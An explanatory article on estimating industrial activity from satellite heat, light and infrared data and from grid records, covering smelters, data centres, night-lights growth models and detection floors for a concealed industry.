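# Measuring Industrial Activity from Space and from Grid Data, and How Small a Hidden Industry Could Be

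## What an industrial site gives off and what a satellite can register

Economists, climate scientists and arms-control researchers may need to measure industrial activity from a distance because official figures can be years late or deliberately inaccurate. Satellites register the light, heat and gases that a plant gives off, and grid operators log the electricity that flows to their customers. Analysts can use either kind of data to estimate how hard a plant is running and, with more difficulty, to infer whether a plant exists.

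The megawatt (MW) is a convenient common unit for comparing detection methods. It measures power, the rate at which something uses energy. A small electric heater draws about a kilowatt (kW), a megawatt is a thousand kilowatts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Every method has a detection floor, the smallest source it can tell from the background under stated conditions. The floor comes in the method's own unit, such as degrees of warming or kilograms of gas per hour, so comparing two methods means converting both floors to megawatts.

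### Energy in, heat out

A plant cannot destroy energy. Over any period long enough for its own temperature to settle, the balance is:

power in = heat rejected + energy stored in products + energy exported

"Power in" includes both fuel and electricity. Indoor lighting, fan motion and noise don't need separate terms, because walls and air absorb their energy almost immediately and warm up slightly.

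A data centre has no product in this sense, because computing stores almost no energy. ACEEE, an American energy-efficiency council, and EPRI (2024), the research institute of the US power industry, both say that nearly all of the electricity becomes heat, which the operator has to remove all year round. A data centre drawing 100 MW therefore gives off about 100 MW of heat. Press releases usually give capacity, though, and Epoch AI, a research group that catalogues large data centres, puts average consumption at 60 to 80% of capacity. Some operators export their heat to district heating networks. The technology is well understood but rare. Uptime Institute's *Heat reuse* (2023) counted nearly 60 documented projects in Northern Europe, the leading region. The exported heat is still released, but at the buildings it warms.

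Aluminium is a better test of the balance, because the metal stores some of the energy used to make it. A smelter passes a current through alumina (aluminium oxide) dissolved in molten salts, and carbon electrodes take up the oxygen. The US Department of Energy (2013) calculates that this needs at least 5.99 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per kilogram of metal. Of that, 0.39 kWh is heat in the molten metal, which escapes as the metal cools, so about 5.6 kWh stays in the metal. The best cells use slightly under 13 kWh per kilogram, and US plants averaged about 15.4 in 1995, so between 57 and 64% of the electricity leaves as heat.

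The Tomago smelter in New South Wales, for example, consumes 950 MW in total, according to Tomago Aluminium's *TAC Aluminum Process Poster* (2022), and produces 590,000 tonnes of aluminium a year, according to the company's *Our Story*. That is 14.1 kWh per kilogram, well within the Department of Energy's range. About 380 MW leaves the site as chemical energy in the metal, and about 570 MW heats the surroundings. The heat figure is probably too low, because the electrodes burn away faster than the chemistry requires and the fuel used to bake them adds more heat.

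### Which signals an operator can choose

Heat is the most tightly constrained by physics of the four signals (light, heat, combustion gases and electricity drawn). The operator cannot change the total heat but can change how it leaves the site. For example, 100 MW may leave as warm air from rooftop fans, vapour from a cooling tower or warm water in a river, and a thermal sensor responds very differently to each.

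An industrial site also needs a supply of energy, but its designers can choose how that energy arrives. Tomago takes its power from the public grid through four transmission lines at 330,000 volts. In hours of strong sunshine, when solar panels meet much of the state's demand, it has accounted for more than 30% of the load left on the New South Wales grid, according to Tomago Aluminium's *Review of System Restart Standard Issues Paper Submission* (2025). A load that large is obvious to anyone with access to the grid data. Emirates Global Aluminium, by contrast, runs its own power plants at its two sites, with a combined capacity of 5,850 MW, according to the Dubai Media Office. Much of the electricity for Indonesia's smelters also comes from the operators' own coal plants, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Indonesia's Aluminum Industry Expansion Hinges on Reliable Electricity Supply*.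 Loads supplied this way may not appear in a national grid's figures.

Where an industrial site's combustion gases are released depends mostly on where its electricity is generated. A smelter with its own coal plant emits nitrogen oxides on site, while the power stations supplying a grid-fed smelter may emit them hundreds of kilometres away. Whatever the power source, an aluminium smelter emits at least 1.2 kg of carbon dioxide for each kilogram of metal, because its carbon electrodes turn into carbon dioxide. A grid-fed data centre has no such minimum, since it burns nothing except the fuel in its backup generators.

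An operator who leaves the grid to avoid its meters usually strengthens the site's other signals. Suppose a 100 MW data centre installs gas turbines that are 40% efficient. It now burns 250 MW of gas, emits the exhaust on site and releases 250 MW of heat instead of 100 MW. Solar panels and batteries would produce no exhaust, but they would cover several square kilometres.

Light is the emission least closely tied to a site's industrial activity. Neither computing nor electrolysis needs outdoor lighting, and 100 kW of floodlighting would be a thousandth of a 100 MW site's consumption. Gas flares and open furnaces produce light as part of the industrial process, but a plant's other light depends on its night shifts, security arrangements and owner's habits.

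### A scale of power

A supermarket is a useful small unit of electricity demand. In 2018, US food stores used 53.3 kWh of electricity per square foot, according to *Food Sales*, a survey report by the US Energy Information Administration. The average supermarket had 42,272 square feet in 2025, according to *Supermarket Facts* from FMI, the American food retailers' association. Multiplying the two and dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of about 0.26 MW.

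| Consumer | Average power | Equivalent in supermarkets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US supermarket | 0.26 MW | 1 |
| Data centre drawing 10 MW | 10 MW | about 40 |
| Tomago aluminium smelter | 950 MW | about 3,700 |
| Data centre campus drawing 1 GW | 1,000 MW | about 3,900 |
| World electricity use, 2025 | 3.3 million MW | about 13 million |

Ten megawatts can power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify agreements on AI. Gigawatt-scale campuses already exist. Epoch AI lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW and Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 MW. These figures cover only the computing equipment, and cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%. Allowing for overheads and idle time, New Carlisle's average draw should be between 750 and 1,250 MW. A site that draws 1 GW uses as much electricity as around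 a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

How large a site looks in electricity statistics depends on the area they cover. The smelter's 950 MW is about a tenth of the electricity that New South Wales uses. For the world, the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) gives demand of 28,600 terawatt-hours (billions of kWh) in 2025 and forecasts 30,700 for 2027, which is a rise of 240 GW in average demand. One more gigawatt would be too small to notice in that rise.

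### What sets a detection floor

A satellite sensor divides the ground into patches called pixels and averages the signal from each into one number. One such signal is thermal infrared, the radiation that objects near everyday temperatures emit. According to *HeatMat* (2026), a paper on a simulator of city heat, the American Landsat satellites record surface temperature every 16 days in pixels 100 m across. The other numbers in the example below are round figures assumed for simplicity.

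One pixel covers 10,000 square metres. Suppose that a surface loses 20 watts per square metre for each kelvin (one degree Celsius) it is warmer than its surroundings, about 6 watts as radiation and the rest to moving air. Warming the whole pixel by 1 K then takes 0.2 MW. Suppose also that only a tenth of the plant's heat passes through roofs and ground, while fans blow the rest away. A plant that warms the pixel by 1 K then gives off 2 MW of heat in total.

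Suppose sensor noise is 0.5 K and the background, meaning what the same pixel would do without the plant, varies by 1.2 K from one image to the next with wind, moisture and sunshine. Independent errors add as squares, so the total error is √(0.5² + 1.2²) = 1.3 K. By a common rule, a signal counts only if it exceeds three times the error, here 3.9 K, which puts the detection floor in a single image at a plant of 7.8 MW. A perfect sensor would barely lower that floor, because most of the error comes from the background.

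Pixel size matters more. In a pixel 1 km across, the same heat spreads over a hundred times the area, and the floor would rise to 780 MW if the errors stayed the same. In practice the errors would shrink somewhat, because a large pixel averages out some of the patchiness below it.

A 16-day cycle yields 23 images a year, of which cloud might leave 12 usable. Averaging N independent images divides the random error by √N, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but it does not reduce systematic error, which is the same in every image. *HeatMat* gives an example of systematic error. Its simulation of a Detroit district matched the pattern of warm and cool places in a Landsat image from July 2024, but the absolute temperatures differed. The paper attributes this to missing corrections in the image for calibration, the atmosphere and how readily each surface emits. If the systematic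 error has typical size b and the random error per image is r, the total error of the average is √(b² + r²/N). The table takes b as 0.5 K.

| Clear images averaged | Floor with random error only | Floor with a 0.5 K systematic error as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.8 MW | 8.4 MW |
| 12 (one year) | 2.3 MW | 3.8 MW |
| 120 (ten years) | 0.7 MW | 3.1 MW |

Nine more years of images lower the realistic floor by less than 1 MW. More images alone would never bring it below 3 MW, but a better correction might.

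That rule also depends on the looks being independent. *Detecting high-emitting methane sources in oil/gas fields using satellite observations* simulated GeoCARB, a proposed instrument that would have observed one region continuously from a fixed position above the equator. Under clear skies, increasing the number of looks from two a day to four did not significantly improve detection, because the errors in successive looks were correlated. Under broken cloud, the extra looks helped by raising the chance of seeing through a gap.

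A satellite that passes over a place every day does not produce a usable measurement every day. Slides on methane for CEOS, the international Committee on Earth Observation Satellites, list a success rate of 3% for the European gas-mapping instrument TROPOMI. That is about 11 usable measurements of a given place in a year, each with a precision of 0.6%. Thermal infrared instruments pass twice a day and succeed 60% of the time, which gives about 440 measurements a year with a precision of 2%. If averaging reduces the error by the square root of the number of measurements, the yearly error is 0.1% for the thermal instruments and 0.18% for TROPOMI. Yet the slides describe the short-wave method, which TROPOMI uses, as essential for mapping emissions. Reflected sunlight carries information about the air right down to the ground, where the sources are. Thermal instruments respond mostly to air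 higher up, and averaging cannot make up for how little signal they receive from near the ground.

### Totals, known sites and unknown sites

*Quantifying methane emissions from the global scale* (Jacob et al., 2022) describes a trade-off between detection threshold, area covered and time between visits for satellite instruments that image single sources. An instrument with fine pixels can detect a small source but covers little ground, so the best instrument depends on the task.

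A region's total output can be estimated without locating individual plants. Jacob et al. assign this task to instruments with pixels of 0.1 to 10 km and a precision better than 1%. Such satellites can measure emissions from a whole gas basin or country, but EESI, an American environmental policy institute, points out that they cannot identify the facility responsible. Errors at individual plants partly cancel in the total, by the same square-root rule as before, but an error shared by all the plants, such as a wrong figure for the gas released per unit of electricity, carries over in full to the total.

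Monitoring means watching a site whose location is known. The analyst can use the finest sensor available (for methane, one with pixels under 60 m), compare the site with its own past, and may be able to get measurements from the ground. In September 2000 an American research satellite photographed the cooling lake of the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas, and the *Multispectral Thermal Imager Project* explains how an analyst can calculate a plant's energy output from the flow and temperature of the water it discharges. For data centres, Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes estimating computing power from the size and number of cooling units in satellite images. Epoch AI expects these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value four times out of five.

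Search, meaning finding a site whose location is not known, is much harder with the same instruments. Epoch AI treats discovery as a separate step and relies heavily on news reports, company announcements and other databases for it. It found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading in the *New York Times* that they were somewhere in that county. Its staff looked through images for cleared land and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana. An owner who wanted secrecy would have tried to prevent that report.

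*How to Catch a GPU*, citing a 2025 work by Clymer, puts the limit for reliable satellite detection of data centres at about 10 MW. That is believable when an analyst is already looking at the right building, but it looks optimistic for a search that has to find the building first. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%), and it warns that many sites under 100 MW may be missing. Epoch AI concentrates on large and mostly American sites, so the 46% is not a detection rate. But even openly labelled data centres are hard to count. *How to Catch a GPU* quotes an estimate by Pilz and Heim that there are 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW worldwide.

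Part of the difficulty is statistical. In the thermal example, random error alone pushes about one pixel in 740 over the three-times threshold. That is tolerable for one known site, but a square of 100 km by 100 km holds a million pixels, so a single image would produce some 1,350 false alarms. The background also varies more, because a search compares each roof with other roofs instead of with its own past.

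Industrial buildings also look alike. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects satellites to spot construction, but says they may struggle to tell a data centre from other industrial buildings and that cooling equipment is the most likely clue. It also suggests using infrared images, since a data centre that runs around the clock may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. A cold store might well do the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore considers satellite and infrared images most useful when inspectors can visit the suspect sites.

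## Night lights as a measure of economic output

Economists use light more than any other signal, although it is the one an operator can most easily switch off. Nearly everything people buy or do after dark needs lamps, satellite images cover almost all inhabited land, and no finance ministry can revise them. *Night Lights in Economics* (Gibson, Olivia and Boe-Gibson, 2020) reports that more than 150 economics papers had used night lights by mid-2019, mostly as a stand-in for missing or doubtful gross domestic product (GDP) figures.

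Most of those papers estimate the output of countries, provinces or towns. Detecting a single lit site on dark ground is a separate problem, and it takes much less light. A satellite can detect a few kilowatts of lamps, but estimates based on its images can still miss a tenth of a country's output.

### How the two sensors record light

The older data come from the Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP), whose US Air Force weather satellites were designed to show clouds by moonlight but also recorded city lights. At night a photomultiplier tube amplifies the incoming light about a million times, and the onboard computer reduces the result to a whole number from 0 to 63. Scientists at NOAA, the US oceanic and atmospheric agency, then average the clear, moonless nights of each year into one map.

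The brightness scale stops at 63, so bright places saturate. *Better Night Lights Data, For Longer* (Gibson 2020) shows that 77% of London's pixels in the 2013 map have the top value and another 10% have 62. Heathrow airport looks no brighter than the suburbs around it.

DMSP images are also blurred. The published grid has cells just under 1 km across, but the sensor gathers light from at least 25 square kilometres of ground and assigns all of it to a much smaller patch in the middle. Position errors, which average 2.9 km, add to the blur. Across 15 large cities, DMSP overstated the lit area by 77% on average, and the overstatement is larger for small places. Gibson and colleagues give the example of Kitonga, Tanzania, which covers 13 square kilometres in the DMSP map and 1.7 in newer data.

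The third fault is the lack of onboard calibration. The sensor's amplification rises as the moon wanes, and the data do not include the setting. Readings also differ between satellites. In 2008, one gave the lit pixels of China an average value of 10.7 and another gave 16.6. Sicily is a good test because its population barely changed in two decades, but its brightness in the DMSP record changes by about 6% a year, compared with 1.7% in the newer data.

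That newer source is the Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite (VIIRS), which has supplied night-light data since April 2012. Its pixels are 742 m across the whole image width, it records 16,384 levels of brightness, and it calibrates itself in orbit against sunlight. It reports radiance, the power leaving a surface per unit area per unit solid angle, in nanowatts per square centimetre per steradian (nW/cm²/sr). The brightest parts of Oxford, which are a car factory and the main shopping area, measure about 160 nW/cm²/sr, and Heathrow measures 499.

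DMSP satellites usually passed over in the evening, while VIIRS passes over at about 1.30 a.m., when most shops and households have turned off their lights. The later hour makes VIIRS less suitable for measuring consumption but may make it slightly better for measuring industry, since much of the remaining light comes from street lamps and from sites that operate or are guarded overnight.

### From light to growth rates

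Most later work either uses or criticises the model that Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, set out. Let y be the true growth of a country's GDP over some period, in logarithms. Nobody observes y, but there are two noisy measures of it:

official growth: z = y + e

growth of lights: x = βy + u

Here β is the elasticity of lights with respect to output, the percentage change in light that goes with a 1% change in GDP. The statistical office's error in measuring GDP is e. TheLIGHT error, u, includes sensor faults and differences in which industries are growing, since a steelworks adds more visible light than a software firm of the same value. The crucial assumption is that e and u are unrelated, which seems reasonable because satellite faults have no obvious connection with a national statistical office's mistakes.

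The next step is a regression of official growth on light growth, which fits a straight line through the countries. Its slope, ψ, is about 0.3: where lights grew by 10% more, GDP grew by about 3% more. The slope is not simply 1/β, because noise in the lights flattens it:

ψ = (1/β) × β²σ²(y) / [β²σ²(y) + σ²(u)]

The σ² terms are variances. In the paper's preferred case, β is 1.15, σ²(y) is 0.054 and σ²(u) is 0.128. Without noise in the lights data, the slope would be 0.87. The noise reduces it to 0.31. Random error in official GDP makes the fit looser but does not change the slope, so the method can use data from countries with poor national accounts.

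The last step combines official growth with ẑ, the growth predicted from lights:

best estimate = λz + (1 − λ)ẑ

The weight λ depends on the relative size of the two measures' errors. It equals V / [V + σ²(e)], where V is the error variance of the prediction from lights. The figures above give V = 0.035.

The data give three quantities (the variance of z, the variance of x and their covariance), but the model has four unknowns. To solve it, Henderson and colleagues use World Bank ratings of statistical capacity to divide 113 low- and middle-income countries into 83 with better statistics and 30 with very poor ones. They assume that 90% of the variation in official growth in the better group is real. This gives official figures a weight of 0.85 in the better group and 0.48 in the poor one. The second weight is sensitive to the assumed share, rising to 0.56 if the share is 100% and falling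 to 0.26 if it is 60%.

Myanmar shows the arithmetic. Between 1992/93 and 2005/06 its official growth averaged 10.02% a year, a total of 1.24 in logarithms over 13 years. For the 113 countries the fitted line is:

ẑ = 0.365 + 0.327x

Myanmar's growth predicted from lights was 3.26% a year, or 0.417 in logs over the whole period, so x was about 0.16. The combined estimate is 0.484 × 1.241 + 0.516 × 0.417 = 0.816, or 6.48% a year. The economy grew to 3.5 times its starting size by the official figures and to 2.3 times by the combined estimate.

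Most of Myanmar's 0.417 comes from the constant, 0.365, and little from the lights. Burundi is an even clearer case, because its predicted growth of 2.89% a year implies that its recorded lights hardly changed in 13 years. The constant is needed to absorb differences between the satellites in use at the start and the end, but it makes the growth predicted from a dim country's lights largely the average growth of the other countries in the sample. Burundi's official growth was −0.71% a year and its combined estimate is 1.13%, but very little of that difference comes from changes in its recorded lights.

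### Where lights add information

With annual data for 188 countries, lights and year effects together explain 77% of the variation in GDP within countries. But most of that comes from the year effects, which capture whatever happened to all countries at once. Lights alone explain about 21%.

Chen and Nordhaus (2011) used a similar method but were more cautious. According to Gibson and colleagues, Chen and Nordhaus concluded that DMSP lights were likely to add information only in the countries with the worst statistics, home to less than 9% of the world's population. They also warned that the data "do not allow reliable estimates of low-output-density regions". The two teams disagree less than these conclusions suggest. By Henderson's numbers, adding lights to the official figures cuts the typical error in 13-year growth from 0.19 to 0.13 in countries with poor statistics, but only from 0.077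 to 0.072 in those with better statistics, which is hardly worth the effort.

Satellite data are poorest for some of the countries with the weakest statistics. In Africa in 2007, each DMSP pixel was based on 4 to 80 nights of data, with the fewest in cloudy equatorial West Africa. Six of the 13 countries on the equator are in Chen and Nordhaus's two lowest classes for statistical quality.

Better sensors improve comparisons between places. Gibson tested VIIRS and DMSP data on almost 300 European regions, where official GDP is reliable enough to serve as a benchmark. For VIIRS, he used data from six winter months to represent 2013 and removed pixels that later, cleaned maps showed as unlit. After adjusting for differences between countries, VIIRS explained 76% of the variation in regional GDP and DMSP explained 46%. Without that adjustment, they explained 43% and 30%. Across four comparisons,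 two of them weighted by population, VIIRS had 80% more predictive power on average.

That test covered only one year, so it shows that VIIRS data are better for distinguishing rich regions from poor ones, but not whether the data can be used to track a region's economic growth.

### Change over time

For a hidden industry, growth matters most, and night lights track growth much less well than they track differences between places. *Nighttime Lights and County-Level Economic Activity in the United States* (Gibson and Boe-Gibson) compared VIIRS lights with the GDP of 3,109 counties from 2014 to 2019. Lights explained 86% of the differences between counties but only 12% of the changes within them. Even the 12% overstates how well lights track growth, because it includes year effects. The figure was still almost 10% with an uncleaned version of the data, whose link to GDP was statistically indistinguishable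 from zero.

*Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space*, a World Bank working paper by Beyer, Hu and Yao (2022), looks at even shorter periods. In a typical developing country, each pixel has only about five usable nights a month. Readings based on fewer nights are noisier, so Beyer, Hu and Yao use variation in the number of nights to work out how much of the movement in lights is noise. For 84 emerging and developing economies, they estimate that a 1% change in GDP goes with a 1.55% change in lights. They find that 98% of the variance in quarterly light growth is noise.

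Their best combined measure nevertheless puts 67% of the weight on growth predicted from lights and only 33% on official growth. The first weight is high because they estimate that two-thirds of the variance in official quarterly growth is error. Lights contribute little to the prediction itself. Its slope is 0.0157, so a 10% rise in lights adds just 0.16 of a percentage point to predicted growth. The rest of the prediction consists of each country's average and effects common to all countries. Repeating the calculation with a slope of zero, which removes lights from the prediction, still gives a weight of 67%.

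Many studies borrow an elasticity from elsewhere instead of estimating their own. After India withdrew most of its banknotes in 2016, one study found that lights in the affected districts fell by 12 percentage points and multiplied this by Henderson's 0.3 to get a 3.6-point fall in output. Dividing the same 12 points by the World Bank estimate of 1.55 would give 7.7, more than twice as large. Neither figure is obviously wrong. The first method gives a cautious prediction that allows for noise, while the second treats the whole fall in light as real.

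*Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024), which discusses the Indian case, shows that the elasticity also depends on the size of the areas. The table gives the percentage change in GDP associated with a 1% change in VIIRS lights within the same area from 2012 to 2019.

| Country | Counties or districts | Provinces or states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Indonesia | 0.01 | 0.09 |
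| United States | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Using larger areas raises the elasticity in China and Indonesia but lowers it in the United States, so there is no standard correction. American lights have also been dimming while GDP has grown by about 2% a year. New types of lamp and concern about light pollution may be partly responsible.

The same study separates the lit area of American counties from the brightness of that area. A 1% increase in lit area is associated with 0.27% more GDP, while a 1% increase in brightness is associated with 0.03% more, which is indistinguishable from zero. A plant built on previously dark ground adds lit area, but VIIRS may record no change when an existing plant doubles its output under the same floodlights.

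*Illuminating the Global South* (Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to night lights. The researchers corrected DMSP data for saturation and blurring, then used machine learning to convert VIIRS data into the same form, to produce a single series from 1992 to 2023. In Africa, India, Indonesia and Mozambique, the corrected series tracks local development better than the raw one, especially over time and in small areas. But their benchmarks are mostly household wealth, schooling and electrification, which are more closely related to lighting than factory output is.

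The correction can also make faint sites harder to find. It subtracts the light that each pixel probably received from its neighbours, which raised the unlit share of the world's pixels in 2012 from 88% to 91%. Much of the light it removes is false light around towns, but some could come from real, weak sources.

### Services, factories and farms

National growth figures combine activities that need very different amounts of light. Gibson and Boe-Gibson therefore repeated their county test by sector. The table shows the share of variation that VIIRS lights explained, and the last column includes year effects.

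| Sector | Differences between counties | Changes within counties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Services | 81% | 21% |
| Private goods production | 75% | 2% |
| Mining, quarrying, oil and gas | 13% | 0.3% |
| Agriculture, forestry and fishing | 2% | 0.4% |

The row for goods production matters most here. Populous counties have more lamps and more factories, so night lights are good at ranking counties by goods production. But the lights barely change when a county's factories expand or contract.

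Flares at oil and gas fields cause the opposite problem, because they produce light where there is little activity. They account for 3% of the light from land worldwide and about 31% in sub-Saharan Africa. Henderson and colleagues left Equatorial Guinea out of their sample because almost all its light came from flares. Infrared sensors can distinguish flares from lamps.

Night lights could be tracking farm output poorly because the sensors are old. Gibson, Zhang and colleagues tested that explanation in *Limits to Measuring Rural Economic Activity and Household Well-being from Space*, using 1,460 rural Chinese counties and 265 townships. They compared DMSP and VIIRS with two Chinese satellites, Luojia-01 and SDGSAT-1, which have pixels of 130 m and 10 m respectively and pass over at about 9 p.m., when people are still awake.

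Newer sensors did not consistently predict farm output, poverty or income better than older ones, and population density mattered far more. Lights, together with data on land cover and climate, explained 47% of the variation in poverty rates in crowded townships but 19% in sparse ones. Industrial sites give off more light than villages of the same area, but less than half as much as towns. Each square kilometre of industrial sites and infrastructure raised a county's total light by 1.6%, compared with 0.7% for village buildings and 3.8% for urban land.

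### Lights as a check on official growth

Night lights are an attractive way to test whether governments exaggerate economic output, because governments cannot edit satellite data. Chiovelli and colleagues cite Martínez (2022) as evidence that lights can help correct the inflated output figures that non-democratic governments often publish.

A test of this kind relies on the slope of reported GDP growth against growth in lights. Random errors in GDP do not bias the slope, but consistent exaggeration makes it steeper. If a group of governments reports 1.3 times the true growth every year, a slope of 0.30 becomes 0.39. A steeper slope in autocracies would therefore be a sign of exaggeration, even if nobody knew the true growth of any single country.

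Slopes can also differ for reasons other than false reporting. In the Chinese, Indonesian and American data they vary with the size of the area, the sensor and the share of people living in cities, and in the county data they vary with the mix of industries. If autocracies differ from democracies in these ways, lying does not explain the whole gap. A convincing test has to compare countries with similar economies, or show that the gap widens when a government has more reason to exaggerate.

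In related work, Beyer and colleagues find that countries where citizens have more say over their government overstate growth less, relative to the light-adjusted figures. This is suggestive, but the adjustment pulls every country's estimate towards typical growth, so a country that reports very fast growth tends to appear to overstate it even if it doesn't.

For a single country, the method can support a suspicion that official growth figures are wrong, but it can rarely prove it. Myanmar's official growth exceeds the combined estimate by a large margin, 3.5 percentage points a year, and Henderson and colleagues point out that its government had reasons to overstate growth. Gaps of half a point, like those for Benin and Ghana, are well within the margin of error. Electricity use can serve as a second check, though it also has weaknesses.

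### The smallest light that registers

A VIIRS pixel with a radiance of 1 nW/cm²/sr emits about 17 watts of upward light, assuming the ground sends light upward diffusely, as matt surfaces do. That radiance equals 0.00001 watts per square metre per steradian. Multiplying it by π gives the total light leaving each square metre, 0.0000314 watts, and the pixel covers 742 × 742 metres, or about 550,600 square metres.

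Lamps use more power than they emit upward as light, because most of the power becomes heat and most of the light falls on the ground. If a third of the electricity becomes light and a tenth of that light goes upward, one-thirtieth of the power is emitted upward as light. At that rate, 17 watts of upward light requires about 520 watts of outdoor lighting.

The figure of 1 nW/cm²/sr is a round number rather than a measured noise level, so it needs checking. Gibson and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment by Tuttle and colleagues (2013) that provides a rough check for DMSP. Tuttle's team took portable lamps to places with no other light on dark winter nights. They needed eight 1,000-watt sodium lamps, shielded to direct the light upward, and the satellites detected even these on only half the nights.

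If 30% of those 8 kW became light and all of it went up, the lamps emitted 2.4 kW. That gives a radiance of about 3 nW/cm²/sr over the 25 square kilometres that DMSP senses at once. VIIRS is more sensitive to dim light, so this is a cautious threshold for it. Most of its advantage comes from its smaller pixels, which cover 1/45 of the area and so record the same lamps at 45 times the radiance.

| Radiance of one VIIRS pixel (nW/cm²/sr) | Upward light | Outdoor lighting needed |
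| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17 W | 0.5 kW |
| 3 | 52 W | 1.6 kW |
| 10 | 173 W | 5 kW |
| 160 (car factory, Oxford) | 2.8 kW | 83 kW |
| 499 (Heathrow airport) | 8.6 kW | 260 kW |

The smallest amount of ordinary outdoor lighting that a satellite can detect on dark ground is therefore between 0.5 and 2 kW. Producing the light in London's brightest pixel takes only about as much power as one American supermarket uses.

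Field evidence suggests that routine data products fall short of this. Noise in monthly VIIRS data is large enough to give some dark areas negative values. In Burkina Faso, DMSP never detected 83 of 147 towns in 21 years, including one with 32,000 people. Early VIIRS data raised the share detected only from 40% to 45%. The lamps in the undetected towns may have been few, scattered or off by 1.30 a.m.

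Another difficulty is that light spills over into neighbouring pixels. In their study of rural China, Gibson and colleagues found crops and an unlit path 3 km from the centre of Xiyang, a village in Henan. A NASA version of the VIIRS data showed those fields at 67% of the brightness of the village crossroads, compared with about 7% in the SDGSAT-1 and Luojia-01 data. This spillover makes a faint new source harder to detect near any settlement. If a pixel already measures 50 nW/cm²/sr and varies by 5% from year to year, a change of three times the usual variation is 7.5 nW/cm²/sr, which takes about 4 kW of new lamps.

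Detecting light in an area also doesn't show that it contains an industrial plant. Chen and Nordhaus (2015) studied 600 one-degree grid squares in Africa, each with fewer than 10,000 people. DMSP showed no light in 72% of them, while VIIRS showed some light in all of them. But each square holds about 22,000 VIIRS pixels. With a threshold of three times the noise, one unlit pixel in 740 looks lit by chance, which is about 30 per square. Real lights in such places mostly belong to farms, roads and villages, and a 2 kW lamp looks the same in any of them.

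These figures cover only the power used by lamps, so the smallest detectable site depends on what share of its power goes to outdoor lighting. If that share is one part in a thousand, a threshold of 1.6 kW corresponds to a site that draws 1.6 MW, and a 100 MW data centre would appear brighter than the Oxford car factory. The same data centre would probably not be detected if its only outdoor lighting were 1 kW of shaded lamps at the gate, and a site of any size could go undetected with its lamps off. Construction is harder to hide, because builders often leave bright lights on all night for security.

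### How much output could go unseen

Henderson's variances also give an estimate of how much activity light-based growth figures could miss at national scale. The square root of V is 0.186, which is the typical error, in logarithms, when 13 years of growth is predicted from lights alone. If true output is higher than the estimate by that amount, the estimate misses 17% of true output. The last column applies the three-times rule.

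| Basis of the growth estimate | Typical error | Share of output hidden by one typical error | Share hidden by three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lights alone | 0.186 | 17% | 43% |
| Lights and official figures, very poor statistics | 0.134 | 13% | 33% |
| Lights and official figures, better statistics | 0.072 | 7% | 19% |

The first row applies to an undeclared industry, because the industry would be deliberately left out of official figures. Quarterly VIIRS data are no more precise. Noise in the sample used by Beyer and colleagues is typically 16 percentage points of light growth, which is about 10 percentage points of GDP growth after dividing by 1.55.

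In a country that uses 1,000 MW on average, an industry that produced 17% of output and used electricity in proportion would draw 170 MW. Smelters and data centres use much more electricity per unit of output than most businesses, so they could draw several times as much for the same share of GDP. These percentages also assume that the industry is as well lit as the rest of the economy, but an industry with only indoor lighting would add nothing to the light that satellites measure, however fast it grew.

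## Infrared from furnaces, kilns and gas flares

Anything hot enough to melt metal or burn gas emits infrared radiation, so switching off the lamps around a furnace does not hide it. VIIRS, the instrument that collects the newer night-light data, also records this radiation. It can detect a gas flare with a quarter of a square metre of flame in a pixel about 750 m across, but only if nothing blocks the view from above.

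### Why a tiny hot source stands out

All objects emit radiation over a range of wavelengths. A hotter object emits more at every wavelength, and its peak lies at a shorter one. Planck's law gives the radiance B of an ideal emitter at wavelength λ and temperature T:

B(λ, T) = c₁ / {λ⁵ × [exp(c₂/λT) − 1]}

With λ in micrometres (µm) and T in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273), c₁ is 1.191 × 10⁸ and c₂ is 14,388, which gives B in watts per square metre per steradian per micrometre. Cool objects emit almost nothing at short wavelengths because the exponential term is very large. The table compares a gas flare at 1,800 K with ground at 300 K.

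| Wavelength | Flare, 1,800 K | Ground, 300 K | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.61 µm (short-wave infrared) | 77,000 | 0.0000013 | 60 billion |
| 11 µm (long-wave infrared) | 690 | 9.6 | 72 |

A VIIRS infrared pixel covers about 576,000 square metres directly below the satellite. If one square metre of flame burns in that pixel, it raises the pixel's radiance at 11 µm by about 0.01%, the same as warming the ground by a hundredth of a degree. At 1.61 µm, the flame emits about 100,000 times as much radiation as all the ground in the pixel.

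Sunlight reduces this contrast by day. If sunlit soil has a radiance of 20 in the same units (a round figure), a flame would need an area of about 150 square metres to match the sunlight in a VIIRS pixel, but only a tenth of a square metre in a pixel 20 m across. Analysts therefore use VIIRS at night. By day they can find hot sources with Landsat or the European Sentinel-2 satellites, whose short-wave pixels are 20 to 30 m across.

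### How Nightfire measures a hot source

VIIRS keeps recording in its short-wave bands at night, when some comparable instruments turn theirs off. *VIIRS Nightfire* (Elvidge, Zhizhin and colleagues, 2013) describes an algorithm that uses these bands to find hot sources worldwide every night and estimate their temperature, area and heat output.

At night the short-wave bands record little except sensor noise. Nightfire flags any pixel that exceeds the average by four standard deviations. A single image holds about two million pixels, so around 60 would pass this test by chance if the noise follows a bell curve. Nightfire therefore estimates a temperature only when at least two bands show a hot source. If the noise in the two bands is independent, chance would produce such a pair about once in 500 images. Charged particles hitting the detector cause further false detections, mostly around South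 America. Requiring two bands removes most of these too.

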